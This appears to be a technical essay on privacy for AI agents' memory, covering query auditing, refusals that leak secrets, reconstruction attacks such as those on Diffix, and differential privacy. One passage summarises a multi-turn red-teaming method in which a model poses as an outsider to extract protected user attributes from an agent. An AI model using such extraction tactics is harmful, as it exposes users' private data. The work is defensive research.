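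They also found a faster rule, which Shmatikov describes. The rule allows an answer only if each person can be paired with someone who has the opposite value and appears in exactly the same questions. Swapping the values within a pair would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal who has which value. The rule sometimes requires refusing harmless questions.

The rule also has to read the data to find the pairs, so its refusals can reveal information. Suppose a database covers only two people, and the querier asks how many of them have diabetes. If exactly one does, the two form a pair and the rule permits the answer, 1. If both or neither do, there is no pair and the rule refuses. The refusal reveals that the two people have the same status, so a querier who already knows whether one of them has diabetes can infer whether the other does.

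### How a refusal can give away the answer

The problem is clearest with questions about maximums. Suppose a database records how many days of sick leave each of five employees took. The querier asks for the largest value, and the answer is 10. The querier then asks for the largest value among the first four employees.

If that is also 10, the auditor can answer, since the fifth employee might have taken any number of days up to 10. If it is lower, say 8, the answer would show that the fifth employee took 10 days, so the auditor refuses. But it refuses only when the fifth employee took 10 days and all the others took fewer, so a querier who knows how the auditor works can infer the fifth employee's number from the refusal.

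The auditor's test for disclosure was correct. Shmatikov gives the general version, again from Kleinberg and colleagues. Each person's value can be no higher than the lowest answer among the questions that include them. A value is revealed when an answer is this upper limit for only one person in the question. If the larger of person 1's and person 2's values is 9, and the larger of person 1's and person 3's is 4, then person 1's value is at most 4 and person 2's must be 9. This test works for an offline audit, where there are no refusals. It fails online because it doesn't account for what the querier learns from a refusal.

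Shmatikov takes two more examples from Kobbi Nissim, one of the researchers who identified the problem. In one, the querier learns that three values add up to 15 and asks for the largest. The auditor refuses to answer. The answer would reveal an exact value only if it were 5, so the querier can infer from the refusal that all three values, which make up the whole database, are 5.

In the other example, values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let the querier narrow any value to a range of 1 or less. The querier asks for the sum of the first two values and gets a refusal. The sum must therefore be so low that both values are between 0 and 1, or so high that both are between 99 and 100. The querier then asks for the sum of the second and third values. The auditor, which records answers but not refusals, answers 50. The second value can't be 99 or more, so the first two are between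 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50.

### Refusals that the querier could have predicted

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing in 2005. An auditor is simulatable if someone who has seen only the past questions, the past answers and the new question could make the same decision about whether to answer. The querier has all of this information and could work out the decision before asking, so a refusal can't tell them anything new about the data.

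To achieve this, the auditor ignores the true answer to the new question. It considers every answer consistent with the history and refuses if any would cause a disclosure. In the sick-leave example, the largest of the first four values could be anything up to 10. An answer of 8 would reveal the fifth value, so the auditor refuses, even if the true answer is 10. The querier learns only that an answer might have been revealing, which they could already work out from the history.

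The auditor can still answer some questions. If the querier instead asks for the largest of the first three values, an answer of 8 would show that the fourth or fifth employee took 10 days, but not which one. An answer of 10 would show that one of the first three did, but again not which one. No possible answer reveals anyone's value, so the auditor answers truthfully.

The drawback is that the auditor refuses many harmless questions. If the five values are drawn independently from the same distribution and there are no ties, the largest is among the first four 80 per cent of the time. The auditor refuses in those cases too, although the true answer would have been safe.

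Another approach lets refusals leak information but tracks what they reveal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that works out everything a querier could infer from each refusal and adds it to the history used to audit later questions. In Nissim's second example, this kind of auditor would have recorded that the first refusal narrowed the first two values to the ends of the range, so it could identify the second sum as dangerous. Working out these inferences requires solving a series of optimisation problems.

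### Allowing a small chance of disclosure

An auditor that refuses whenever any possible answer would be revealing is too strict when values have known limits. If values lie between 0 and 100, the sum of any two could be 0, which would reveal both, so the auditor would have to refuse every sum from the start. Yet if the values are independent and spread evenly over the range, the chance that a sum of two narrows either value to a range of 1 or less is one in 10,000.

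Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also defined disclosure in terms of probability. They divide the range of possible values into small intervals. For each person and interval, they compare the probability that the value lies there before and after the answers. The answers are safe if

1 − λ ≤ (probability after) / (probability before) ≤ 1 / (1 − λ),

where λ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The same test works for a yes-or-no fact. If one user in ten has diabetes and λ is 0.2, the querier's estimate may move from 10 per cent to anywhere between 8 and 12.5 per cent. In the invented figures for the meal-planning application, a single reply with blood-sugar-conscious advice raised it to 25 per cent, which would fail the test.

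To decide whether to answer a question, the auditor generates many random databases that fit the past answers and computes the answer from each. It refuses if more than a small share of those answers would fail the test. The refusal is still simulatable because the auditor never consults the real data when deciding. The method guarantees that, over a fixed number of questions, any querier has at most a small, chosen probability of causing a disclosure.

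This test still rules out a sum of two values. If the sum is 50, neither value can be above 50, so the probability of every interval above 50 drops to zero. A sum over a thousand people changes the probabilities for each person much less. The guarantee also depends on the auditor's assumption about what the querier believed beforehand, so it doesn't cover someone who already knows most of the values in the group.

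The number of refusals depends heavily on the size of the database. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, found that an auditor of sums refuses few questions when the database is large. In a database of n people, n independent sums (sums the querier can't work out from earlier answers) determine every value, so the auditor can answer at most n − 1 of them. This limit may not matter for years in a company of 10,000 employees, but a family of four that shares an agent can get answers to at most three independent sums.

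If all queriers share one history, an attacker can use up the limit and force the auditor to refuse almost everything others ask later.

### Refusing, lying or both

Personal facts are often statements rather than numbers. Controlled query evaluation is a form of auditing for databases of logical statements, and it can give false answers as well as refuse. Biskup and Weibert's *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation* traces it to work by Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet in 1983 and by Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian in 1995. The system keeps a list of secrets and a log, which starts with what the querier is likely to know already and grows with each answer. Before each reply, a component called the censor checks whether the log and the new answer would together imply a secret. If they would, the system refuses or lies.

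Confidentiality means that, for every secret, there is another possible database where that secret isn't true but the same questions would have produced exactly the same replies. The querier therefore can't be certain that the secret is true.

For some secrets, only one answer needs to be hidden. In Biskup and Weibert's example, a job applicant's terminal illness must stay secret, but the system may reveal that an applicant is healthy. For an applicant's gender, both answers must be hidden, since ruling out one reveals the other. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Enforcing Confidentiality in Complete Information Systems* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2004) compares 12 cases, which vary by which of these two kinds of secret is protected, whether the querier knows the list of secrets, and whether the system refuses, lies or does both.

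**Refusing.** If the querier knows the list of secrets and the censor's rule, refusing only when the true answer would reveal a secret is unsafe, for the same reason as in the sick-leave example. *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert) describes the remedy for a database that can answer every question with yes or no: the system refuses if either answer would reveal a secret, regardless of which is true. This applies the idea behind simulatable auditing to logic. If the querier doesn't know what is on the list, the system can refuse less often, because the querier can't tell which answer the system was avoiding. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) found that for unknown secrets protected in both directions, refusing can give more useful answers than lying while hiding the same facts.

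A system that lies doesn't reveal that it is hiding something, but it may run out of safe lies. Suppose a user's diabetes and coeliac disease are both secrets, and the querier already knows that the user has one or the other. If the querier asks whether the user has diabetes, "yes" gives away one secret and "no" gives away the other. From the first question on, a system that only lies must therefore stop the querier from learning that any group of its secrets includes a true one. It can't do this if the querier knew that beforehand.

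A system that can both lie and refuse lies while a safe lie exists and refuses when every answer would be harmful. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) sets out the rules for databases that can also answer "I don't know". If only "yes" would reveal a secret, the system says "I don't know" when the truth is yes. It gives the same reply when it really doesn't know, so the querier can't tell the two cases apart.

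All three methods depend on the log. If the querier knows something relevant that isn't in the log, the censor may approve an answer that lets the querier infer a secret.

### When an agent says "I can't discuss your health"

An agent's memory is like the databases that can answer "I don't know", because it has no record of most facts. Suppose an outside application asks a user's agent whether the user has diabetes, and the agent replies, "I can't discuss the user's health." What the application learns from this refusal depends on whether the agent would also have refused if it had a different record, or no record, of whether the user has diabetes.

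In an example with invented numbers, 10 per cent of users have a record of having diabetes, 30 per cent have a record of not having it, and 60 per cent have no record either way. The agent either answers truthfully or refuses. The application knows the agent's rule and these percentages.

| When the agent refuses | Chance that a refusal comes from a user with recorded diabetes |
|---|---|
| Only if diabetes is recorded | 100% |
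| If the store records either answer | 25% |
| If diabetes is recorded or there is no record | 14% |
| Always | 10% |

A model told to protect sensitive information would naturally follow the first rule, which discloses the diagnosis every time. The middle two rules satisfy Biskup and Weibert's definition because the application can't be certain of the diagnosis. But that definition considers only what remains possible, and a refusal under either rule still gives the application more reason to suspect the diagnosis. Only the last rule, which is fixed, makes a refusal uninformative.

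Language models don't follow such rules exactly, but even inconsistent refusals can reveal a lot. If a model refuses 90 per cent of the time when diabetes is recorded and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't, a refusal raises the probability that diabetes is recorded from 10 to 67 per cent.

To make refusals simulatable, a developer would have to ensure that the decision to refuse doesn't depend on the user's records. Software or a second model could make that decision from only the question and the transcript so far. It would also have to decide what counts as a health question without looking at the user's memory. A question about putting walnuts in a salad is a health question only for someone with an allergy, so if the model refuses it because of a recorded allergy, the refusal reveals the allergy.

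A refusal can also leak a protected value by quoting it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested nine configurations of models and software in which the model had already seen such a value. In 895 adversarial trials, the value appeared in the final answer 52 times, and 27 of those answers were refusals. Three of the nine configurations never leaked, so better models may avoid this mistake. A fixed refusal message sent by ordinary software would rule it out.

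A model can also reveal a secret without refusing anything, by avoiding the subject. When Holtzman and West told models writing stories to actively hide a secret word, the models wrote about things far removed from it. With a stronger instruction, a second model trying to match the secret to one of two stories chose the wrong one more often than chance. A querier who knew this could reverse the guess.

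Lying would avoid suspicious refusals, but an agent should be honest, and people rely on what it tells them. Biskup and Weibert prefer refusal for a hospital database because doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose medication. If an agent hides its user's nut allergy by telling a restaurant there is none, the user could be seriously harmed. Even "I have no record of that" is a lie if the record exists. The agent would also have to remember each lie and repeat it in later sessions. An agent can avoid both lying and openly refusing by giving the generic advice it would give anyone, though such advice is less useful.

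### What an auditor of free text would need

Controlled query evaluation starts from a list of secrets. Its designers let the list include statements that aren't true of the person, because they assume the querier may know what is on it. An agent's developers could easily miss this precaution. If their software builds the list from the user's own records, "diabetes" appears on it only for people who have diabetes, so anything that reveals the list also reveals the diagnosis. A safer list would cover the same conditions for everyone.

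The auditor also needs a way to decide what follows from the transcript. In the logical databases that Biskup and Weibert study, a program can check whether one set of statements implies another. No such procedure exists for evidence like a month of recipes, which suggests that someone has diabetes without proving it. A language model can estimate what a reader would infer, but it may miss an inference that a cleverer querier would make. It would also have to guess what the querier knew at the start.

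Software could adapt the sampling method of Kenthapadi and colleagues. Before answering, it would invent many user memories that fit the transcript, some with diabetes and some without, and have the model answer the question from each. If the replies differed enough to shift the odds of diabetes beyond the tolerance, the agent would refuse. The decision to refuse wouldn't depend on the user's real memories. But every question would require many model calls, and the invented memories would have to resemble those of real users. A small sample could also miss subtle patterns like those in the lists of random numbers that Fairoze and colleagues studied.

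Finally, the agent must track each querier's history across accounts, which was already a problem for overlap control. If the agent can't reliably tell who is behind an account, the cautious choice is to treat all outside queriers as one. The agent could then refuse a doctor's question because of what it told a shopping application. The same history would need to include the agent's web searches and tool calls, since these also reach outsiders.

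### Tracking disclosure over a session

Several recent systems do part of this work, mostly as offline audits. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* measured how much an agent's memory revealed as it grew. Every five sessions, the researchers gave a language model all the summaries the agent had written so far and asked it to infer 24 attributes of the user, with the option to answer that it had no basis for an inference. The model did not see its guesses from earlier checks. This method measures what someone with access to the summaries could infer. To audit a particular querier, the model would need to read that querier's transcript instead.

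*Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) tests an agent by questioning it over many turns. Each scenario lists attributes that the agent must not disclose. A language model plays an outside party with a plausible reason to want one of them, and plans each step from the agent's last reply. The model is instructed to draw out the attribute gradually, or to obtain related information that reveals it. Such a test can find weaknesses before release, but it doesn't stop a real querier.

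*Keep Security!* (2025) checks answers against a written policy. A language model receives a summary of the confidential discussion and decides whether an answer discloses any of it. Its judgements agreed perfectly with those of human annotators on the subset they checked. But the model assesses one answer at a time, so it could approve a series of answers that disclose the secret only in combination.

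The closest thing to an online auditor is the history-based defence that Patil and colleagues tested. However, each agent had access to its own data when deciding whether to answer, so its refusals may have revealed something about that data.

These approaches are also hard to compare. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows an agent through databases, documents, tools and memory under a single privacy policy. A system that tracks disclosure in conversation could therefore do well on existing tests and still miss what the agent reveals through a search query.

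## Noise, reconstruction and differential privacy

Auditors protect a database by refusing some questions, but each refusal may itself reveal something. A curator can instead answer every question and add a small random error, or noise, to each answer, which hides individuals while keeping the totals useful. Choosing how much noise to add is difficult because an amount that hides a person in one answer may not hide them in a thousand.

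### Averaging the noise away

In the legal department with one woman, a snooper could ask how many of the 12 members were men or had taken long-term sick leave. The true answer was 12 if the woman had taken such leave and 11 if she hadn't. If the curator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 to each answer, a single answer, such as 19 or 4, reveals almost nothing about her. But if the curator draws a new error each time, the snooper can ask the same question 1,600 times and average the answers, which reduces the standard deviation of the error to 10/√1,600 = 0.25. A snooper who concludes that she took leave if the average is above 11.5, and that she didn't if it is below, will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

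*Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes what the curator and the snooper can each do next. The curator can reuse the same error when a question is repeated. The snooper can then get a new error by rewording the question, for example by replacing "men" with "people who are not women". In response, the curator can make the error depend on which records the question covers, so that equivalent questions get the same error. This last step would be hard for an agent, because a querier can reword a request endlessly and the software can't reliably tell which requests are equivalent.

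Recognising every rewording still wouldn't be enough. The snooper can ask many different questions that all cover the same person, and combine the answers.

### Rebuilding a database from noisy counts

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this method can recover most of a database. In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as 1 for diabetes and 0 for no diabetes. The attacker already knows enough about everyone to tell them apart. Each question asks how many people in some group have a 1, and every answer is within E of the truth. In *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020), Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues set out two results:

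- An attacker who asks about every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ questions, can recover all but at most 4E of the bits.
- An attacker who asks about random groups needs only on the order of n questions. With high probability, they can recover all but about E² of the bits, up to a constant factor.

The first result implies that if a database covers 100 people and every count is within 5 of the truth, the attacker recovers at least 80 of the 100 secrets. The attacker looks for any list of bits that fits every answer to within E, and at least one exists because the true list fits.

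Suppose the attacker's list is wrong about more than 4E people. Then it gives a wrong 0 to more than 2E people, or a wrong 1 to more than 2E people. In the first case, one of the attacker's questions covers exactly the people with a wrong 0. They all have a 1, so the true count is more than 2E, while the list gives a count of 0. The curator's answer is within E of the true count, so it is more than E away from the list's count, and the list doesn't fit. The second case works the same way. The attacker has asked every question, so they don't need to know in advance which one rules out a bad list.

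For 100 people, that means about 10³⁰ questions, so nobody could carry out this attack. The second result makes it practical. If a list is wrong about w people, its count for a random group typically differs from the true count by at least about √w, even when errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Noise can therefore hide a bad list only if E is about √w or more, so w can't be much larger than E². In a database of 10,000 people, an error of 10 in every count would leave on the order of 100 bits wrong. To find a good list quickly, the attacker lets each bit take any value between 0 and 1, fits the values to the answers with linear programming, and rounds each value to 0 or 1.

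To stop the fast attack, the curator needs errors of at least about √n, or 100 in this database. Making only a quarter of the answers that noisy isn't enough, because an efficient attack still works if the rest have small errors.

Preventing reconstruction is also not enough to protect privacy. A curator could answer every question from a random half of the database and double the results. No attacker could reconstruct the unused half, but the answers might reveal everything about the people in the half that was used.

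### The attack on Diffix

Aircloak's Diffix let analysts ask an unlimited number of statistical questions about a private database. It added noise, withheld small counts and restricted the query language. Aircloak reported that the French data protection authority had evaluated Diffix against European anonymity criteria. From December 2017 to May 2018, the company offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

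Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' identification numbers and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status. Their main obstacle was that Diffix added more noise for every condition in a query, so listing the members of a random group one by one would have made the answers too noisy to use.

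They avoided this by using arithmetic to select the clients for each question. One question, for example, doubled each client number, raised the result to the power 0.7, and included the client if a certain decimal digit was less than 5. This selects about half the clients nearly at random, but counts as a single condition. They generated 3,500 such questions by changing the constants. The noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 4, well below √n even for the smallest group they attacked, which had 73 loans. They reconstructed four groups, 455 loans in all, without error.

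In simulations with 100 people and the same noise, accuracy passed 95 per cent after 1,150 questions and 99 per cent after 2,050. Each reconstruction took less than four seconds on a laptop. The attacker didn't need the list of clients either. In another simulation, the same method found 11 of the 12 client numbers in use within a range of about 100, with no false positives.

Aircloak then banned mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. In 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around the ban when they attacked a database of taxi rides. They used the latitude of each pickup, which the system didn't treat as identifying, and recovered the method of payment with over 95 per cent accuracy. They also recovered about 90 per cent of the social security numbers in full by working out one digit at a time. Aircloak restricted the query language again.

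*When the signal is in the noise* (2018) describes another attack on Diffix, which exploits the way its noise depended on the data. A later redesign, described in *Diffix Elm* (2022), doesn't let analysts specify which people a count includes, and its developers tested it against a version of the linear attack. The redesign may well block the known attacks, but it gives no assurance against untried ones. The US Census Bureau ran a larger reconstruction in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

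### Why no useful release can prevent all inference

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet this standard in general.

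In their example, someone knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little about Gross's height until a database publishes women's average heights by nationality. The person can then calculate her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

The proof turns this into a general method. Suppose a user's door code is 4071 and a company's payroll total ends in 2350, which no outsider could have guessed. Someone who knows both numbers adds them, drops any fifth digit, and gives the snooper the result, 6421, as a hint. Since the payroll digits could be anything, the hint alone is consistent with every possible door code. When the company publishes its payroll total, the snooper subtracts 2350 from 6421 to get the code. Any release that contains new information can serve as the key to a secret in this way. Adding noise doesn't prevent this,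 because the hint can include enough redundancy to work with an approximate answer.

Dwork and Naor accept that such a snooper is "arguably contrived", but argue that no curator can rule out every harmful combination of a useful answer and outside knowledge. Differential privacy therefore gives a relative guarantee. An insurer might still learn Gross's height from the published averages, but would have been almost as likely to learn it if Gross's record had not been in the database.

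### The definition and its consequences

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. Let M be the whole random process that turns a store into what the querier sees. Two stores D and D′ are adjacent if they differ only in the protected unit, such as one record. As Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, states the definition, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent stores D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

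Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ = 0, this is ε-differential privacy, and no output can be more than e^ε times as likely under one store as under the other. If ε is 0, both stores give the same distribution of outputs, as when software leaves a record out of the prompt and everything else the agent uses. If ε is 0.1, the probabilities can differ by up to about 10 per cent.

The second parameter, δ, permits rare failures. A system that published one randomly chosen record from a store of 1,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, so δ needs to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

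Randomness alone doesn't satisfy the definition of differential privacy. A language model usually samples its words at random, but if a record makes some reply a million times more likely, ε is at least 13.8. If a system always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and changing a record changes that reply, no finite ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1.

Zhang points out that the inequality limits how often a system can show its sources. A reply that quotes an identifiable record word for word would be impossible if the record weren't in the store, so the right-hand side of the inequality is δ, however large ε is. The system may therefore show that record with probability at most δ. An agent that tells a querier which memory it used can't give that querier a meaningful guarantee about the memory.

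Privacy losses add up over a conversation, a property called composition. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its replies, each given the earlier ones. If the probability of the first reply can differ by a factor of at most e^ε₁ between adjacent stores, and that of the second by at most e^ε₂, the probability of the two together can differ by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). This holds even if the querier chooses each question after reading the previous answer.

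In the invented figures for the meal-planning application, blood-sugar-conscious advice was three times as likely for users with diabetes, and no reply shifted the odds by more than that. Each reply therefore has an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. Over four replies, these add up to about 4.4, and e^4.4 is about 81, the same factor by which four such replies in a row multiplied the odds of diabetes.

More careful accounting can lower the total noticeably, but only when each ε is small. For 100 answers with ε = 1 each, Zhang reports that the best general bound is about 83.5 instead of 100, if δ is allowed to be one in a million. With ε = 2 each, the bound is 199.6 instead of 200. A privacy budget caps this total, and a system with many documents can keep a separate budget for each document.

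Post-processing a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee, provided the processing doesn't read the private data again. Anything the querier works out from a transcript is a function of that transcript, so the same bound applies however much computing power or outside knowledge they have. Similarly, if software releases one differentially private result and a model writes replies from that result alone, the replies add no privacy loss, however many there are. This no longer holds if the model also reads the user's records while writing.

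### From ε to a querier's suspicion

The definition compares outputs, but a user will care more about what someone could conclude. Let s be a store in which the user has diabetes and s′ an adjacent store in which they don't. By Bayes' rule, a querier who sees the transcript y updates the odds as follows:

P(s | y) / P(s′ | y) = [P(y | s) / P(y | s′)] × [P(s) / P(s′)].

With δ = 0, differential privacy keeps the first ratio on the right between e^−ε and e^ε. The transcript therefore multiplies the prior odds by at most e^ε, whatever those odds were.

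If one user in ten has diabetes, the prior odds are 1 to 9. With ε = 2, the transcript can multiply them by up to 7.4, which gives odds of 7.4 to 9, or a probability of about 45 per cent.

| ε for the whole transcript | Largest change in the odds | Highest probability after a 10% suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 45% |
| 5 | 148 times | 94% |
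| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.96% |

The agent could reach the 45 per cent limit by making a single random choice. With ε = 2, it could choose the kind of advice that matches the user's condition with probability 88 per cent and the other kind with probability 12 per cent, then use the same choice in every later reply. Of 1,000 users, 100 have diabetes. About 88 of them would get blood-sugar-conscious advice, and about 107 of the 900 without diabetes would get it too. Someone who sees that advice, even in a thousand recipes, can only conclude that the user is one of these 195 people, 45 per cent of whom have diabetes. As a result, about 12 users with diabetes would get unsuitable advice, and about 107 users without it would avoid sugar for no reason.

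The simulatable auditor of Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim also limited how far a querier's beliefs could move, but it required an assumption about what the querier believed beforehand. Differential privacy requires no such assumption. Alvim proved that when every possible store is adjacent to every other, a mechanism is ε-differentially private if and only if, for every prior belief, seeing the output multiplies the probability the querier assigns to each store by a factor between e^−ε and e^ε.

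Differential privacy is also a stronger guarantee than a limit on min-entropy leakage, the measure based on a querier's chance of guessing a secret in one try. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, showed that an ε-private output leaks at most log₂(e^ε), or about 1.44ε, bits about one individual, even to someone who knows everyone else's data. But low leakage doesn't imply differential privacy. A system that very rarely prints a message that only one particular memory store could have produced has low average leakage, but it isn't ε-private for any finite ε.

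At large values of ε, the guarantee rules out very little. Zhang calculates that, for a test of whether a record is in the store, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most 0.46 when ε is 1, but by as much as 0.9999 when ε is 10. Three of the five private document-retrieval systems in Zhang's survey ran their main tests at ε = 10, and Zhang found no reason for that value based on actual deployments. A system may still resist known attacks at that setting, but because of its particular design, since the guarantee would allow an almost perfect attack.

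### Record, attribute or person

The value of ε means little until the developer states which stores count as adjacent. Suppose an agent has four notes about a user's diabetes: the diagnosis, a metformin prescription, a reminder to buy test strips, and a habit of counting carbohydrates.

If the protected unit is one record, adjacent stores differ in one of these notes. The guarantee then limits what a querier can learn about whether the agent holds the diagnosis note when the other three notes are in both stores. A store with all four notes differs from a store with none by four records, so the bound for that comparison is 4ε. With ε = 2 per record, the bound is 8, and a suspicion of 10 per cent could rise to 99.7 per cent. In a more extreme example from Zhang, a patient has 20 records, each with a guarantee of ε = 10, so the general bound for the patient is 200. The allowance for rare failures,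 δ, grows even faster. With ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 per record, two records already give a δ above 2, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

If the unit is an attribute, such as diabetes, adjacent stores may differ in everything the agent holds about it. Kim and colleagues chose this unit for agent memory. It fits the question a querier would ask, but it requires someone to identify every record that depends on the attribute. If the software files the metformin note under "food" and leaves it out of the comparison, the stated ε does not bound what the note reveals.

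Protecting a whole person means comparing stores that differ in all of that person's records. This works well for a hospital database, where most of the data stay the same, but in a personal agent's memory everything would change. With a small ε, the agent would have to give each user nearly the same replies it would give anyone else, which defeats the purpose of having a memory.

The guarantee also depends on whether the definition compares stores with and without a record or stores in which the record has different values. A guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record gives 2ε for replacing it, since a replacement is one removal and one addition. But the comparison must include values the record might have had, not only its real value. Alvim describes a small company where everyone earns the same salary. If the definition considers only whether each employee takes part, with their real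 salary, the average is always the same. The company can publish the average without noise and satisfy the definition with ε = 0, because nobody can tell who took part, but doing so reveals everyone's salary.

### How often a private answer can be right

The most serious limit for agent memory applies to questions with one exact answer. Suppose a store holds one of m equally likely values, and any two of the m possible stores are adjacent. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent answers correctly when the stored value is i.

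Now fix the true value as j. The agent answers j with probability pⱼ. For any other value i, differential privacy requires the agent to give the answer i with probability at least e^−ε·pᵢ, because it gives that answer with probability pᵢ in an adjacent store. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

pⱼ + e^−ε · (sum of pᵢ over all i other than j) ≤ 1.

Averaging this over all m values of j, and writing p for the average chance of a correct answer, gives p + (m − 1)·e^−ε·p ≤ 1. Therefore

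p ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1).

Alvim and colleagues derived this limit and showed that an agent can reach it. The best method gives the true value with exactly this probability and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. In their example, a database reports which of six cities gave a candidate the most votes, with ε = ln 2. The best private answer is right 2/7 of the time (about 29 per cent), and each wrong city comes up 1/7 of the time. Noise designed for numbers is right only 22 per cent of the time, because it is more likely to return cities near the true one on a list whose order is arbitrary.

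The table shows the limit for several facts that an agent might store.

| Stored fact | Possible values | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| Month of an appointment | 12 | 20% | 40% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Date of an appointment | 365 | 0.7% | 2% | 29% | 98% |
| Four-digit door code | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |

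With ε = 1, an agent could give the correct appointment date less than 1 per cent of the time. To be right 99 per cent of the time, it would need an ε of about 10.5. The transcript could then change the odds between two dates by a factor of up to 36,000. If the agent had to recall a code, each extra digit would add about 2.3 to the ε needed for the same accuracy. Allowing the privacy guarantee to fail on rare occasions hardly helps, because it raises the maximum probability of a correct answer by at most δ.

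The limit applies to whatever the querier concludes from the whole transcript, so a better model, a longer reply or a second model that cleans up the answer can't get around it. The limit is on accuracy averaged over the possible values. An agent that always answers "12 March" is right for every user with an appointment on that date, but it does no better than chance overall. If some values are much more likely than others, a guess may often be right, but the querier could have made the same guess without the agent.

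Coarser answers are easier to protect. With ε = 5, the agent can name the correct month 93 per cent of the time, but the correct date only 29 per cent. A compromise between privacy and accuracy is therefore possible for facts that have few possible values, such as whether to suggest low-sugar food, but not for door codes and number plates, which have many.

An agent's memory therefore can't give a querier exact recall while also providing a strong privacy guarantee against that querier. Dwork and Naor explain why with a comparison to encryption. An encrypted message can be useful to its recipient and useless to an eavesdropper because only the recipient has the key. In a database that anyone may query, the legitimate user and the adversary "are one and the same", so any answer that informs the user also informs the adversary.

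An agent can avoid this conflict by treating queriers differently. It can give its owner the exact appointment date, which isn't secret from them, and give a meal-planning application only differentially private replies. If a scheduling application needs the exact date, the owner must choose to disclose it. The privacy guarantee can then cover only other facts, and only to the extent that the date doesn't reveal them.

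### Questions about groups

The same guarantee reduces accuracy very little for questions about large groups. Suppose a hospital database covers 10,000 patients, 900 of whom have diabetes. Changing one patient's record changes the diabetes count by at most 1. The curator can add noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error of size t is proportional to e^(−εt). Changing the true count by 1 then changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

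The average size of the error is 1/ε. With ε = 1, the published count is within 3 of the truth about 95 per cent of the time, so researchers might see 898 instead of 900. With ε = 0.1, it is usually within 30, which is still accurate enough for many purposes. Each patient gets a guarantee as strong as the one that made an appointment date almost impossible to recall.

The difference lies in how much one person's data can change the correct answer. Changing the stored appointment can turn any date into any other, so a private system has to leave all 365 dates plausible. Changing one patient's record can turn a count of 900 only into 899 or 901, so the noisy answer can stay close to the true count. Alvim and colleagues show this with two questions that each have six possible answers. With ε = ln 2, the best private count of the votes a candidate received from five voters is exactly right 4/9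 of the time, while the best private answer to the other question, which asks for a city, is right 2/7 of the time. When the count is wrong, it is also usually close to the true number, an advantage the city answer doesn't have.

More questions still mean more noise. If researchers want 100 counts and the total ε must stay at 1, the curator can allot 0.01 to each, which raises the average error to 100. That is 1 per cent of all the patients, but 11 per cent of those with diabetes. The same error matters more in a smaller group. An average error of 1 hardly affects a count of 900, but when four family members share an agent, it could change "one of you has diabetes" to "none" or "two".

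## Privacy budgets when a memory holds many people's records

An organisation's shared memory can hold records on enough people that adding noise only slightly reduces accuracy. A clinic's agent might have thousands of notes about patients, and a company's agent might have years of messages from staff. But people rarely ask these agents for counts. They ask questions in ordinary language and expect sentences in reply, so developers have to add the noise somewhere in the process that generates the reply from the documents.

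In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds the documents most relevant to each question and gives them to the model along with the question. Researchers have built several differentially private versions of RAG since 2024. Their guarantees limit how much the probabilities of different answers can change between stores that differ in one document. Some versions spend the privacy budget on every answer, some whenever a particular document is used, and others once in advance.

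### Letting documents vote on each word

*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach. The software retrieves, say, 40 documents and gives each one to a separate copy of the language model, which proposes the next word of the answer. The software picks a popular proposal, with some randomness, and shows it to all the copies, which then propose the word after it. Changing one document changes at most one of the 40 proposals, so a little randomness can hide that document's influence.

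A later variant of the method chooses each word with probability proportional to e^(εv/2), where v is the number of votes for that word and ε is how much of the privacy budget the choice uses. Suppose ε is 1 and 30 of the 40 copies vote for "novel", giving it a weight of e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. Nearly all of the roughly 50,000 other words in the model's vocabulary have no votes and a weight of 1, so the software picks "novel" about 98 per cent of the time. It almost never picks a word with a single vote, which has a weight of only 1.6, so the method can pass on what many documents agree about but not what only one of them contains.

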